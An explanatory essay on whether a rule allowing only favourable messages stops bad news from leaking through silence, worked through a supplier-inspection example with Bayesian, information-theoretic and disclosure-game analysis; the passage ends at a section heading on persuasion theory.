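# Does forbidding negative messages stop negative information from leaking between agents?

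## The rule, and why silence still carries information

Under a positive-only rule, an agent (a person, a firm or a program) may send another agent favourable messages or stay silent, but may not send unfavourable ones. An employer has such a rule if it lets managers write references only for former staff they can recommend. Similarly, the designer of a system in which several AI programs divide up a job might let a program endorse a data source to the others but not warn them against it. Such a rule is usually meant to stop bad news from spreading beyond the agent that has it.

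Whether the rule keeps bad news from leaking depends partly on how people and machines interpret messages and silence, which is a question for experiments. But the arithmetic of probability also limits what any such rule can do. If a favourable message gives the agent receiving it any evidence of good news, then its absence must be evidence of bad news, which can be anywhere from very weak to conclusive.

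The sender is the agent that holds the information, and the receiver is the agent that may or may not be told. Silence here means the lack of a message on a matter where the receiver knows that a favourable message could have come. An accountant who never mentions a client's cooking is not silent about it in this sense. A leak occurs whenever the sender, by speaking or not speaking, changes the receiver's belief about the bad state.

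That definition is based on what the receiver comes to believe, not on how a message is worded. *MNC* (2026), a paper on private communication between AI agents, illustrates why with a scheduling task. Some agents know why their users are busy, and a coordinator needs only one free hour. Deleting words such as "medical" or "legal" from the agents' messages does not make the reasons safe, because the coordinator may be able to infer them from the remaining pattern of busy hours. Under this definition, praise is also a leak, since a receiver who learns that something is good learns that it isn't bad. This is unavoidable when there are only two states, because any information about one is also information about the other.

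### One example, three versions of the rule

Agent A inspects suppliers and agent B buys from them. Both know from experience that 80 suppliers in 100 are sound and 20 are bad. A's inspections are always correct. The only message A may send B about a supplier is "recommended", and A never sends it about a bad one.

The rule has three versions, which differ in how often A recommends the suppliers that deserve it. Under a must-praise rule, A has to recommend every sound supplier. Under a may-praise rule, A may recommend a sound supplier but doesn't have to, and might be too busy, forgetful or choosy to do so. Under a graded rule, A may recommend only suppliers above some standard, so a merely adequate one never gets a message, however diligent A is.

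These versions differ in the speaking rate, s, which is the share of sound suppliers that A recommends. Must-praise sets s at 1, while may-praise allows any value from 0 to 1. If 20 of the 80 sound suppliers meet the standard of a graded rule, s can be at most 0.25. A may have its own interests in speaking or keeping quiet, and a designer may set s on purpose, but for now s is just a number that B knows.

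Machine-learning researchers have studied the same structure under the name of positive-unlabeled learning. A program must learn to tell positive cases from negative ones using data in which only some of the positives, and none of the negatives, are labeled. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that doctors have found in a patient and usually omits those the patient does not have, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to a patient without the disease or to one who never went to a doctor. The survey's "label frequency", the share of positive cases that are labeled, is the same quantity as the speaking rate.

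### Why the posteriors must average to the prior

Before B hears anything, B's probability that a given supplier is bad is 20%. This is the prior. The probability B holds after a message, or after silence, is the posterior, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(bad | silence) = P(silence | bad) × P(bad) / P(silence)

Suppose 80 out of 100 suppliers are sound and A recommends half of those (s = 0.5). A says nothing about the other 60 suppliers, which are the 20 bad ones and the 40 sound ones it passed over. So a supplier that A doesn't mention is bad with probability 20/60, or 33%.

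Now take B's two possible posteriors and weight each by how often it comes up. Praise comes up 40% of the time and leaves B at 0%. Silence comes up 60% of the time and leaves B at 33%. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is the prior again. This holds for any message system whatever. Every bad supplier either draws praise or draws silence, so

P(bad) = P(bad | praise) × P(praise) + P(bad | silence) × P(silence)

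and the right-hand side is just the weighted average of the posteriors. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, proves the general version in one line and adds the intuition: someone who expects to change their mind in a particular direction on getting more information ought to have changed it already.

B's prior of 20% is a weighted average of its estimates after praise and after silence, so it must lie between them. If praise lowers B's estimate below 20%, silence must raise it above 20%. If silence leaves the estimate at exactly 20%, praise does too, and "recommended" conveys no information. The only exception is if A is never silent, but A would then have to recommend every supplier, including the bad ones. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), which studies senders with a limited stock of messages, excludes the single-message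 case at the outset because a single message can convey nothing beyond the prior.

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on Read the Sequences, illustrates a violation of the identity with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Each inference may sound plausible on its own, but they cannot both be right.

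A trusting B makes the opposite mistake. It lowers its estimate of the risk after a recommendation but doesn't raise it after silence. At s = 0.5, this B assigns a 0% chance of being bad to the 40 recommended suppliers and a 20% chance to the other 60. Its average estimate is 12%, although 20% of the suppliers are bad, so B underestimates the overall danger even though A hasn't lied. Many real receivers may reason this way. If so, the rule keeps negative information from them by relying on an error in their reasoning.

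The identity fixes only the average of B's estimates. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a set of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if it averages to the prior, and proves that every such set can be produced by some signal. So a rule can raise suspicion slightly about many suppliers or greatly about a few. At s = 0.1, B hears nothing about 92 suppliers in 100, and the silence raises its estimate from 20% to just under 22%. At s = 1, B hears nothing about 20 in 100, and its estimate rises to 100%.

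### The silence formula

Write p for the share of sound suppliers. Silence falls on all the bad ones, a share 1 − p of the total, and on the sound ones that A does not recommend, a share p(1 − s). Hence

P(bad | silence) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − s))

For p = 0.8, and again out of 100 suppliers:

| Speaking rate s | Suppliers recommended | Suppliers that draw silence | Chance of "bad" after silence |
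|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 72 | 28 | 71% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The more reliably A praises sound suppliers, the more suspicion A's silence creates about a supplier. Going from never praising to praising half the sound suppliers adds 13 points to that suspicion, and going from 90% to 100% adds 29. Another essay on Read the Sequences makes the converse point with gaps in the fossil record. Few creatures leave fossils, so a missing fossil is only very weak evidence that the creature never lived.

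The formula holds whether A chose silence or A's message was lost, as long as the receiver knows how often each happens. The same expression appears in Liang's account of the email game, a coordination problem that the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. One agent's computer sends an automatic email in one of two states of the world and stays idle in the other, and the network loses each email with probability ε. An agent who receives no email should assign the idle state a probability of (1 − p) / (1 − p + pε), where p is the prior for the state that triggers an email. Replacing ε with 1 − s gives the silence formula.

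A single value of s can hide differences between groups of suppliers. Bekker and Davis separate data in which every positive case has the same chance of a label from data in which the chance depends on the case's attributes, as when richer patients are more likely to see a doctor. Suppose half the sound suppliers and half the bad ones are large firms, and A recommends 90% of the sound large firms but only 10% of the sound small ones. Over all sound suppliers, s is still 0.5. But if B knows the rate for each group, B will put the chance that a supplier is bad, given A's silence, at 71% for a large firm and 22% for a small one. Knowing only the overall rate, B would put it at 33% for both. Bekker and Davis also describe a pattern in which positive cases that resemble negative ones are the least likely to get a label. A graded rule produces this pattern, leaving barely adequate suppliers unrecommended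 along with the bad ones.

### How much a ban removes

Information theory measures how much B learns in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin, and B's uncertainty about a supplier with a 20% chance of being bad is 0.72 bits. Murray's Edinburgh course lecture *Communication channels and Information* (2010) defines the mutual information between a channel's input and output as the uncertainty about the input beforehand minus the average uncertainty left once the output is known.

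If A could speak freely and reported on every supplier, B would learn all 0.72 bits. Under a must-praise rule, A can't say "not recommended", but B still learns all 0.72 bits because it can infer the same thing from A's silence.

At s = 0.5, B has no uncertainty left about the 40 recommended suppliers. It has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each of the other 60, which each have a one-in-three chance of being bad. The average over all suppliers is 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.55 bits, down from 0.72, so B has learned 0.17 bits per supplier. At s = 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.48 bits.

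Engineers call this kind of channel a Z channel. One of its two symbols always arrives intact, and the other sometimes turns into the first. Murray describes it as "Ink gets rubbed off, but never added". A good supplier may lack a recommendation it deserves, but a bad one never receives one by accident. Bad suppliers are harder to identify when more good ones also lack recommendations, but forbidding A to criticise does not by itself leave any good supplier without one.

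### What silence meant before the ban

So far A has had no other way of talking. In practice a ban usually comes into a channel that people already use, and the silence in that channel already has a meaning. To see how the ban changes it, let r be the share of bad suppliers that A reports when free to do so. Silence then falls on a share 1 − r of the bad suppliers and a share 1 − s of the sound ones:

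P(bad | silence) = (1 − p)(1 − r) / ((1 − p)(1 − r) + p(1 − s))

When r and s are equal, everything cancels except the prior, so silence is neutral. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) contains a continuous-time version of this result. A decision-maker divides her attention between two sources, each of which could reveal a different state. If she divides it equally, her belief does not change while no news comes in. If she gives one source more attention, her belief drifts for as long as that source produces nothing. When r is larger than s, silence is reassuring. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) treats the extreme case, in which only bad news can arrive and an agent grows steadily more optimistic about a project as long as it hears none.

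A positive-only rule sets r to zero. Suppose that 20 of 100 suppliers are bad, and that A used to report 90% of the bad ones and recommend half of the sound ones, as inspectors may well do if they see their job as catching problems. A reported 18 suppliers as bad, recommended 40 and said nothing about 42. Only 2 of those 42 (5%) were bad, so B could take silence to mean that a supplier was sound. After the ban, A says nothing about 60 suppliers, of which 20 (33%) are bad.

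The ban has done much of what its designer wanted, cutting what B learns about each supplier from 0.61 bits to 0.17. Liang's notes explain why it could not have increased what B learns. Folding one message into another is a "garbling" of the original signal, and no garbling can help a receiver in any decision. The 18 suppliers that A would have reported as bad now look like one-in-three risks, which is much better for them.

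The ban harms the 40 sound suppliers that A never got round to praising. B's estimate of the chance that any one of them is bad has risen from 5% to 33%, although neither the suppliers nor A's opinion of them has changed. The effect depends on how much risk B accepts. If B avoids any supplier with more than a 25% chance of being bad, it used to buy from 82 suppliers and now buys only from the 40 that A praised. The sound but unpraised suppliers lose B's business, and the 18 that the ban was supposed to shield gain none, because B still avoids them. If B accepts a risk of up to 40%, it buys from all 100. The unpraised suppliers then keep B's business, but B also buys from 18 bad suppliers that A would have warned it about without the ban.

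### Repeated silence

One silence at s = 0.5 is fairly weak evidence that a supplier is bad, but several together are stronger. B starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the supplier is bad. A bad supplier always draws silence and a sound one draws it with probability 1 − s, so each independent silence multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − s), which here is 2. The probability that the supplier is bad therefore rises from 20% to 33% after one silence, 50% after two, 67% after three, 80% after four and 89% after five.

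A low speaking rate slows this down but doesn't stop it. At s = 0.1, a single silence barely changes B's estimate, but fourteen in a row move it past even odds. A designer who checks only one round of messages may therefore find almost no leak, even if the channel will leak most of the secret over a few months.

Economists who study learning have long used models in which only good news can arrive. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a technology that produces a breakthrough only if it is valuable, so the public grows more pessimistic while no breakthrough comes. The paper also proves that, if everyone can see everything, this kind of learning never ends in the efficient outcome when both options are good. The problem is the same as for the sound supplier who receives no praise, except that it develops over time, as observers can't tell a run of bad luck from a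 lack of merit.

All this assumes that the silences are independent, meaning that A decides afresh each time whether to recommend a sound supplier, which often isn't true. If A overlooked a supplier in March because its file was missing, and the file is still missing in April, the April silence adds no information. A graded rule is the clearest case. Suppose 20 of the 80 sound suppliers meet the standard, A always recommends those 20, and the grades stay fixed. A is then silent about 60 adequate suppliers and 20 bad ones, so B estimates a 25% chance that any one of them is bad. That estimate is still 25% after fifty silences, because A never recommends the adequate suppliers either.

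### What B has to know

B can learn from A's silence only if B knows that A looked, that A could have spoken, and what rule A follows. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the intruder. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the case to work out when such reasoning is sound. His main condition is that the missing sign should be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For B, this means that a recommendation must be more likely for a sound supplier than for a bad one, given everything else B knows.

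The condition fails if nobody looked. Stephens points out that a man who has not gone outside will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has been there, so not seeing them is no evidence about bears. Likewise, if A has inspected no suppliers, silence leaves B's estimate that a supplier is bad at 20%. Suppose instead that A inspects a random half of the suppliers and recommends every sound one it finds. If B cannot tell which suppliers A inspected, the effective speaking rate is 0.5 and silence raises B's estimate to 33%. If B can tell, say from A's travel records, B can split the suppliers without a recommendation into two groups. The 10 that A inspected are certainly bad, and the 50 that A did not inspect stay at 20%. B can therefore identify half of the bad suppliers by combining A's silence with travel records that contain no opinion about any supplier.

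Silence also carries no information if A could not have got a message through. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who covers up any bear tracks, so that clean snow is no longer evidence either way. Computer scientists who study networks have made this point precise, because engineers save bandwidth by "sending a message by not sending a message", a phrase that Goren and Moses quote in *Silence* (2018). They stress that silence can be informative only if a message would have arrived in other circumstances. When the sender is reliable, the receiver can infer from silence the fact it was meant to convey. When the sender may crash, the receiver can infer only that either the fact holds or something has failed. If A must praise every sound supplier but cannot send messages a tenth of the time, B is back at s = 0.9, and silence implies a 71% chance that the supplier is unsound, instead of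 100%.

Adding senders can make silence conclusive again. Goren and Moses show that if at most f senders can fail, a receiver can rely on silence from f + 1 of them, because at least one must have been working. For example, if two inspectors follow a must-praise rule and at most one of them can fail, a supplier recommended by neither is bad.

What B can learn from silence also depends on timing. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with the observation that unsent messages can carry information in synchronous systems, where the participants share a clock and every message arrives within a known time. Without that time limit, B can never be sure that a recommendation isn't still on its way.

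B's knowledge of the rule is the premise most likely to fail in practice, because B usually has to estimate s from A's past recommendations, which are not enough to determine it. Suppose A has recommended 40 suppliers in 100. If 80 are sound and A recommends half of them, a supplier A doesn't recommend has a 33% chance of being unsound. If only 40 are sound and A recommends them all, that chance is 100%. If all 100 are sound and A recommends 40% of them, it is zero. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2018) explains that, in general, either a scarcity of positives or a low label frequency can explain a missing label, and the data alone cannot show which explanation is right, so B needs outside knowledge of p or s.

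When B is uncertain about s, a message about one supplier can also change what B believes about another. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A praises every sound supplier and that A never praises anyone. After A says nothing about a first supplier, B puts the probability that it is unsound at 33%. If A then recommends a second supplier, B learns that A praises every sound supplier, so the probability that the first is unsound rises to 100%.

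B is worst off when it doesn't know about the ban. If A used to report 90% of the bad suppliers and B assumes it still does, B will think a supplier A says nothing about has a 5% risk of being bad, when the true risk is 33%. The ban then hides the bad suppliers very well, and the sound ones lose nothing by going without praise, because B has a false belief about what A's silence means. B will keep that belief until enough of the 60 suppliers A said nothing about have turned out badly.

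## Game theory: what silence means when the sender chooses whether to speak

In the supplier example, B knew the speaking rate s. Suppose now that A chooses when to recommend a supplier and earns a commission on everything B buys. If A recommended only half of the sound suppliers, B would see a 33% risk in each unrecommended supplier, and A could remove that risk for any sound one by recommending it. So A recommends all 80 sound suppliers. The speaking rate rises to 1, and B can be certain that the remaining 20 are bad. A's commission thus makes a may-praise rule work like a must-praise rule.

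Economists call this unraveling and worked it out between 1978 and 1981. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered people who are better than average in a market that pays everyone for average quality. If they can get a certificate, the best of them do so first. The average of the rest then falls, which gives the next best a reason to follow, so certification "unravels from the top down". Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News* made similar arguments.

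### What the argument assumes

In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns a commission that grows with the quantity he sells. He may report or conceal each fact but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. The buyer shows "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be.

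This result needs five premises. First, messages are verifiable, so A can withhold information but can't fake it. Second, messages cost nothing to send. Third, B knows that A has the information and can therefore tell when A is withholding it. (Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know".) Fourth, A always wants B's estimate to be as high as possible. Fifth, B draws the right inference from silence and A expects B to do so, which laboratory experiments can test.

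The inference from silence depends on an easily overlooked premise about what A wants. If A were a competitor of the suppliers, it would recommend none of them, so its silence would leave B's estimate at 20%. If B couldn't tell whether A was a competitor or a commission agent, silence would raise B's estimate, but not to 100%.

Milgrom's proof uses the identity from the previous section, that posteriors average to the prior. The salesman could always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as it would be if she knew all the facts. But averaged over all cases, her actual estimate and her fully informed estimate both equal her prior estimate. Since the actual estimate is never lower than the fully informed one and has the same average, it can never be higher either.

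Milgrom considers and rejects one way to avoid this conclusion. If the buyer resolved to ignore every report, the salesman would have no reason to make any, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Milgrom finds this unreasonable because the buyer would have to ignore precise, verified information about her purchase. He therefore requires her to act in her own interest after any report she might receive.

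### Five grades, with and without a ban

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reduces the argument to a simple game. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the truth.

Suppose the five numbers are grades, all equally likely. If no sender ever spoke, the receiver's best guess would be the average, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 would get a higher guess by revealing it. A receiver who expects those senders to speak will take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3 and guess 2. That gives the sender with a 3 a reason to speak. Silence then means 1 or 2, the guess falls to 1.5, and the sender with a 2 speaks as well. Silence can now only mean 1, and a sender with a 1 gets the same guess whether it speaks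 or not. The players work through these steps before anyone speaks, so even the first silence means 1.

Now suppose a rule forbids messages about grades 1 and 2. Senders with a 5, 4 or 3 have the same reasons to speak as before. A sender with a 2 still has a reason to speak but isn't allowed to, so the chain stops there and silence means "1 or 2".

The ban hides only the difference between the two bad grades. The receiver still knows for certain whether the grade is bad, and it learns 1.92 bits instead of 2.32. A sender with a 1 gains half a grade from the ban and a sender with a 2 loses half a grade, so a rule meant to protect bad performers harms some of them. Nothing changes for anyone else.

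A designer who wants to hide more has to forbid some good news as well. If senders may reveal only a 5, silence could mean any of the other four grades, and the chance that a silent sender has a 1 or a 2 is 50%, not much above the receiver's initial 40%. This hurts senders with a 3 or a 4, who can no longer show that they are better than a 1.

A limit on message length can do something similar. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts about a product, and finds an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the weakest one he reported. If a product has ten test scores and the salesman may give three, she infers from a report of 9, 9 and 8 that the other seven are 8 or lower. The salesman sends only the best news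 available even though nobody has banned bad news, and an omission is much weaker evidence than in the five-grade game.

### When speaking costs something

Unraveling depends on senders who gain only slightly by speaking, such as the one with a 2, and even a small cost may deter them. Verrecchia (1983) built the standard model of this. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) restates its central condition, that a sender at the threshold is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when its own quality, minus the cost of speaking, equals the average quality of all senders below it.

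Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and speaking costs c. Senders below a threshold t stay silent, and their average quality is t/2. A sender at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of senders stay silent, and the receiver's estimate after silence is 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody speaks and the receiver learns nothing from silence.

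Senders as a group gain nothing by paying to speak. The receiver's estimates average 0.5 whatever the senders do, so when 80% of them pay 0.1 to speak, their average return is 0.42. Before learning their quality, they would all be better off if they agreed to keep quiet, but once a sender knows that its quality is high, it wants to speak.

With separate grades, silence can have two different meanings at the same cost of speaking. Suppose there is no ban in the five-grade game and speaking costs 0.6 of a grade, so a sender with a 2 nets 1.4 by speaking. If the receiver takes silence to mean "1 or 2" and guesses 1.5, that sender stays quiet and the receiver is right. If the receiver takes silence to mean 1, the sender speaks and the receiver is again right. Bertomeu and colleagues show that models with disclosure costs often have several equilibria. They argue for the one with the highest estimate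 after silence, because the senders who would benefit from this more charitable interpretation are exactly those it describes, so they could credibly propose it.

Bertomeu and colleagues give a further reason why a cost of speaking does not always stop unraveling. When extremely bad outcomes are fairly common, being grouped with the silent is so damaging that senders speak despite the cost. In their example, quality follows a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a bell curve. However low the threshold, the sender at the threshold is at least one unit better than the average of those below it, so a cost of less than one unit never keeps senders silent. The opposite happens when the worst outcomes differ very little. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies senders whose information differs only in age. One more day matters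 less and less as information gets older, so any positive cost of certification prevents full disclosure, and senders certify only fresh information.

In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, the receiver may not know what speaking costs a particular sender. A sender with good news may therefore stay silent because the cost is high, and a sender with a negative cost (a benefit from speaking) may volunteer bad news. They fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies, including years when managers published no earnings forecast. Many of the forecasts were worse than analysts expected, which could not happen in a model with a single fixed cost. The estimated costs varied enormously from case to case, and silence lowered the expected result by only an estimated 0.11 standard deviations. They calculated that figure from how often managers published forecasts and how good those forecasts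 were on average, not from share prices, and they assumed that investors' estimates average to the prior. The figure is therefore what a correct reasoner should conclude from a manager's silence, and investors may conclude something else.

They also describe a way round the cost, and it matters for any restricted channel. Suppose the receiver can see how much a sender spends, even when the spending buys no verification. A sender whose quality is too low to justify the full cost could then spend an amount equal to its quality, and the receiver could infer its quality from the amount. This would convey the sender's bad news in full without any unfavourable message, though it is doubtful that such senders would choose to do this, since they would have nothing left after paying.

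### When the sender may know nothing

Dye (1985), and later Jung and Kwon (1988), dropped the assumption that the sender always has the information. Silence is then weaker evidence of bad news because the sender may know nothing, as when A had inspected only half the suppliers. When quality is graded, a sender who knows something unfavourable can also stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

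Let quality again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let k be the chance that the sender is informed. An uninformed sender can't prove that it is uninformed. An informed one speaks if its quality is above a threshold t and otherwise stays silent. The receiver who hears nothing is facing one of two groups:

- uninformed senders, a share 1 − k of all cases, with an average quality of 1/2
- informed senders below the threshold, a share kt of all cases, with an average quality of t/2

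The receiver's estimate after silence is the average over both groups. An informed sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between revealing t and getting that estimate, so

t = ((1 − k)/2 + kt²/2) / ((1 − k) + kt)

Multiplying out gives kt² + 2(1 − k)t − (1 − k) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − k) − (1 − k)) / k

The threshold is also the receiver's estimate after silence. The sender says nothing in a fraction √(1 − k) of all cases.

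| Chance the sender is informed (k) | Estimate after silence (t) | Cases that end in silence | Silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When a sender has a 50% chance of being informed (k = 0.5), silence lowers the receiver's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41, because most silent senders have nothing to report. As k rises, the receiver becomes more suspicious of silence and more senders speak. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates these two effects. If senders kept the same threshold for speaking, a higher k would always lower the receiver's estimate after silence, because more of the silence would be concealment. The lower estimate then gives some of the silent senders a reason to speak.

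Even then, unraveling is far from complete. When 99 senders in 100 are informed, the 9% of informed senders with the worst news still stay silent, as the uninformed one does. That share falls to 1% only when about one sender in 10,000 is uninformed. A small chance that the sender is uninformed therefore keeps a good deal of bad news hidden, provided the receiver can't tell which senders are uninformed.

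A positive-only rule adds little to this. At k = 0.5, a ban on reporting any quality below 0.4 changes nothing, because informed senders with quality that low were already staying silent. Raising the limit to 0.5 moves the estimate after silence only from 0.414 to 0.417. The ban matters more at k = 0.9, where a limit of 0.5 raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.30. Informed senders with qualities between 0.30 and 0.5 are worse off, because they would otherwise have spoken up to avoid being taken for something worse. The inspector in the earlier example, who reported 90% of bad suppliers before the ban, was not choosing reports to raise the estimate. A ban removes a lot of information only if senders had been volunteering bad news for some other reason, as the inspector was.

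### When speaking doesn't prove that nothing is hidden

In Dye's model, the sender has one piece of evidence or none, so once it has spoken, the receiver knows that it is hiding nothing. Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, study senders who may have any number of pieces. These senders become more selective as the receiver has more reason to think they have evidence, which is the opposite of Dye's result.

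In Antić and Pei's model, a long line of agents face the same question, such as whether hard work pays. Each agent sees one new report on it and, with probability δ, also receives whatever reports the previous agent passed on. Agents can drop reports but can't invent them. Each wants the next agent to be optimistic, as a parent might want a child to believe that hard work pays so that the child will study. They prove that when δ is close enough to 1, agents conceal everything except the single most favourable kind of report.

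Suppose reports come in three kinds. If hard work pays, 30% of reports are excellent, 40% are good and 30% are poor. If it doesn't, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. Agents pass on the excellent and good reports and drop the poor ones. One more good report multiplies the next agent's odds that hard work pays by 4/3, since good reports are more common in that case. But it also reveals one more gap in the line of reports where earlier agents may have dropped poor ones, and those gaps tend to be longer if hard work doesn't pay. By Antić and Pei's formula, the extra gap multiplies the odds by 3/4 when δ is two thirds, which exactly cancels the effect of the good report. When δ is 0.9, the gap multiplies the odds by 0.63, so passing on a good report lowers those odds by 16% overall. When δ is above two thirds, agents therefore can't keep up the habit of passing on good reports, and only excellent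 ones get through.

Antić and Pei show this reversal only for some equilibria of their model. The model has many, including odd ones in which agents hide the best reports and pass on the second best. They therefore consider only equilibria in which swapping a weaker report for a stronger one always raises the next agent's belief, or in which agents pass on everything above some cutoff. They also check a single encounter between one sender and one receiver, where the sender has an unknown number of reports. The cutoff version of the result still holds there, but the version based on beliefs doesn't. The reversal of Dye's comparison therefore comes mainly from uncertainty about how much evidence the sender has, and doesn't require a long line of agents.

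Agents can leak more information as they become more selective. Antić and Pei find that, in the most informative of the equilibria with a fixed cutoff, the information reaching the next agent rises steadily with δ, even as whole categories of report disappear from the channel. The next agent learns more from the number of excellent messages. A designer who monitored only the wording would see the messages become more positive and might wrongly conclude that the channel was leaking less.

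### When two agents must agree to speak

Adding senders who can each speak alone can make silence more informative, as Goren and Moses showed, but requiring the senders to agree makes it less informative. In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, Onuchic and Ramos (2023) study teams that decide together whether to publish a result that may reflect well on one member and badly on another. They find that teams often publish only some of their results, because an outsider who sees nothing can't tell whom to blame.

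In *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, Avoyan and Onuchic work out the case of two members, where the value of the result to each is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If either member can publish alone, the usual unraveling occurs, and an observer who sees nothing can put both values at 0. If both must agree, the observer's estimate of each value after silence is 0.38. Call this estimate t. Each member agrees to publish only if its own value exceeds t, so the observer sees the result only when both values do. Averaging one member's value over all the silent cases and setting that average equal to t gives t² − 3t + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.38. The pair stays silent 62% of the time. In Dye's model, a single sender would have to be uninformed in 38% of cases to produce the same estimate, although here both members always know their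 own values.

Silence reflects worse on the member with more power over the decision. If one member decides almost everything, an observer who sees silence infers a value near 0 for that member and keeps an estimate near 0.5 for the other. There is also an equilibrium in which the pair publishes everything even when both must agree. It requires that the observer would assume the worst of both members if they stayed silent, which never happens in that equilibrium. Avoyan and Onuchic note that it disappears under stricter requirements on such beliefs. Requiring two agents with different interests to approve every recommendation could therefore make silence weaker evidence without forbidding any message, but it would also block many recommendations that one of the two wanted to make.

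### Praise that nobody can check

So far, a favourable message has been proof of good news. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) asks what a receiver can learn from cheap talk, meaning messages that can't be verified and don't directly affect the sender's payoff. If the A that earns a commission can recommend bad suppliers without any risk of being caught, it recommends all 100. B knows why and ignores the recommendations, so its estimate for every supplier stays at 20%. Nothing leaks about the bad suppliers, but B also can't use the channel to find the good ones.

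Partly reliable praise has an intermediate effect. If A recommends 90% of the sound suppliers and half the bad ones, B sees a 56% risk in an unrecommended supplier, compared with 71% when A praises no bad suppliers. The risk in a recommended supplier rises from zero to 12%. Letting A praise bad suppliers protects them more than forbidding A to criticise them, but it works by making the recommendations less trustworthy.

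Crawford and Sobel's own model has a milder conflict of interest. Quality lies between 0 and 1, B wants its decision to match the true quality, and A wants the decision to exceed the true quality by a fixed amount, the bias. They proved that A can convey only a rough range for the quality, and that the number of possible ranges falls as the bias grows. If quality is spread evenly and the bias is 0.1, there can be at most two ranges, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". B responds to the first with 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. When the quality is exactly 0.3, A wants B to choose 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so A has no reason to prefer either message. Once the bias reaches 0.25, A can convey nothing.

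Banning negative words doesn't prevent any of this. A can convey two ranges with two signals, "recommended" and silence. With a bias of 0.02 there can be five ranges, which A can convey with four strengths of praise plus silence. A might then call a supplier in the second-lowest range "quite good", and B would treat the supplier accordingly. Cheap talk gets its meaning from A's habits alone, so a ban on unfavourable wording restricts A only if it also leaves A with too few distinct messages.

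### Sender and receiver with the same goal

Now suppose that A loses money whenever B buys from a bad supplier. A no longer wants B to think well of every supplier, so the motive behind unraveling is gone. A does want B to know which suppliers are bad, but the ban stops A from telling B directly. If "recommended" is the only message and A can't send it about a bad supplier, A's best option is to recommend every sound one, so that B can take silence as a warning. The speaking rate is 1 and B's estimate after silence is 100%, just as when A worked for commission.

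Agents with a common goal can communicate more through a restricted channel than agents in conflict. If A may choose its words freely and B trusts it, they can assign each of the five grades its own favourable phrase, so B learns the grade despite the ban. A shared goal gives both agents a reason to agree on a code, but it doesn't ensure that they use the same one. If A recommends every sound supplier while B believes that A mentions only outstanding ones, B will not take A's silence as the warning A intended.

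The speaking rate stays low only if A has some reason to leave sound suppliers unpraised. Speaking may be costly, A may not know which suppliers are sound, it may need a second agent's approval, or it may want to keep B uninformed. But an A that earns a commission or shares B's losses will be tempted to speak whenever it finds a sound supplier, unless someone has fixed its rule in advance.

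## Persuasion theory: what silence means when the rule is fixed in advance

When A earned a commission and decided case by case, it recommended all 80 sound suppliers, and B could be sure that the other 20 were bad. Suppose B buys only from suppliers it thinks have at most a 30% chance of being bad. A then earns commission on 80 suppliers. If A could commit in advance to recommending only 33 of the sound ones, B would put the chance that any one of the other 67 was bad at 20 in 67, just under 30%. B would then buy from all 100, and A would earn commission on 20 more suppliers than before.

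Economists say a sender has commitment when it fixes a rule for what it will say before it knows the facts, and the receiver can rely on that rule. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of what a sender can achieve with such a rule.

### The prosecutor's investigation

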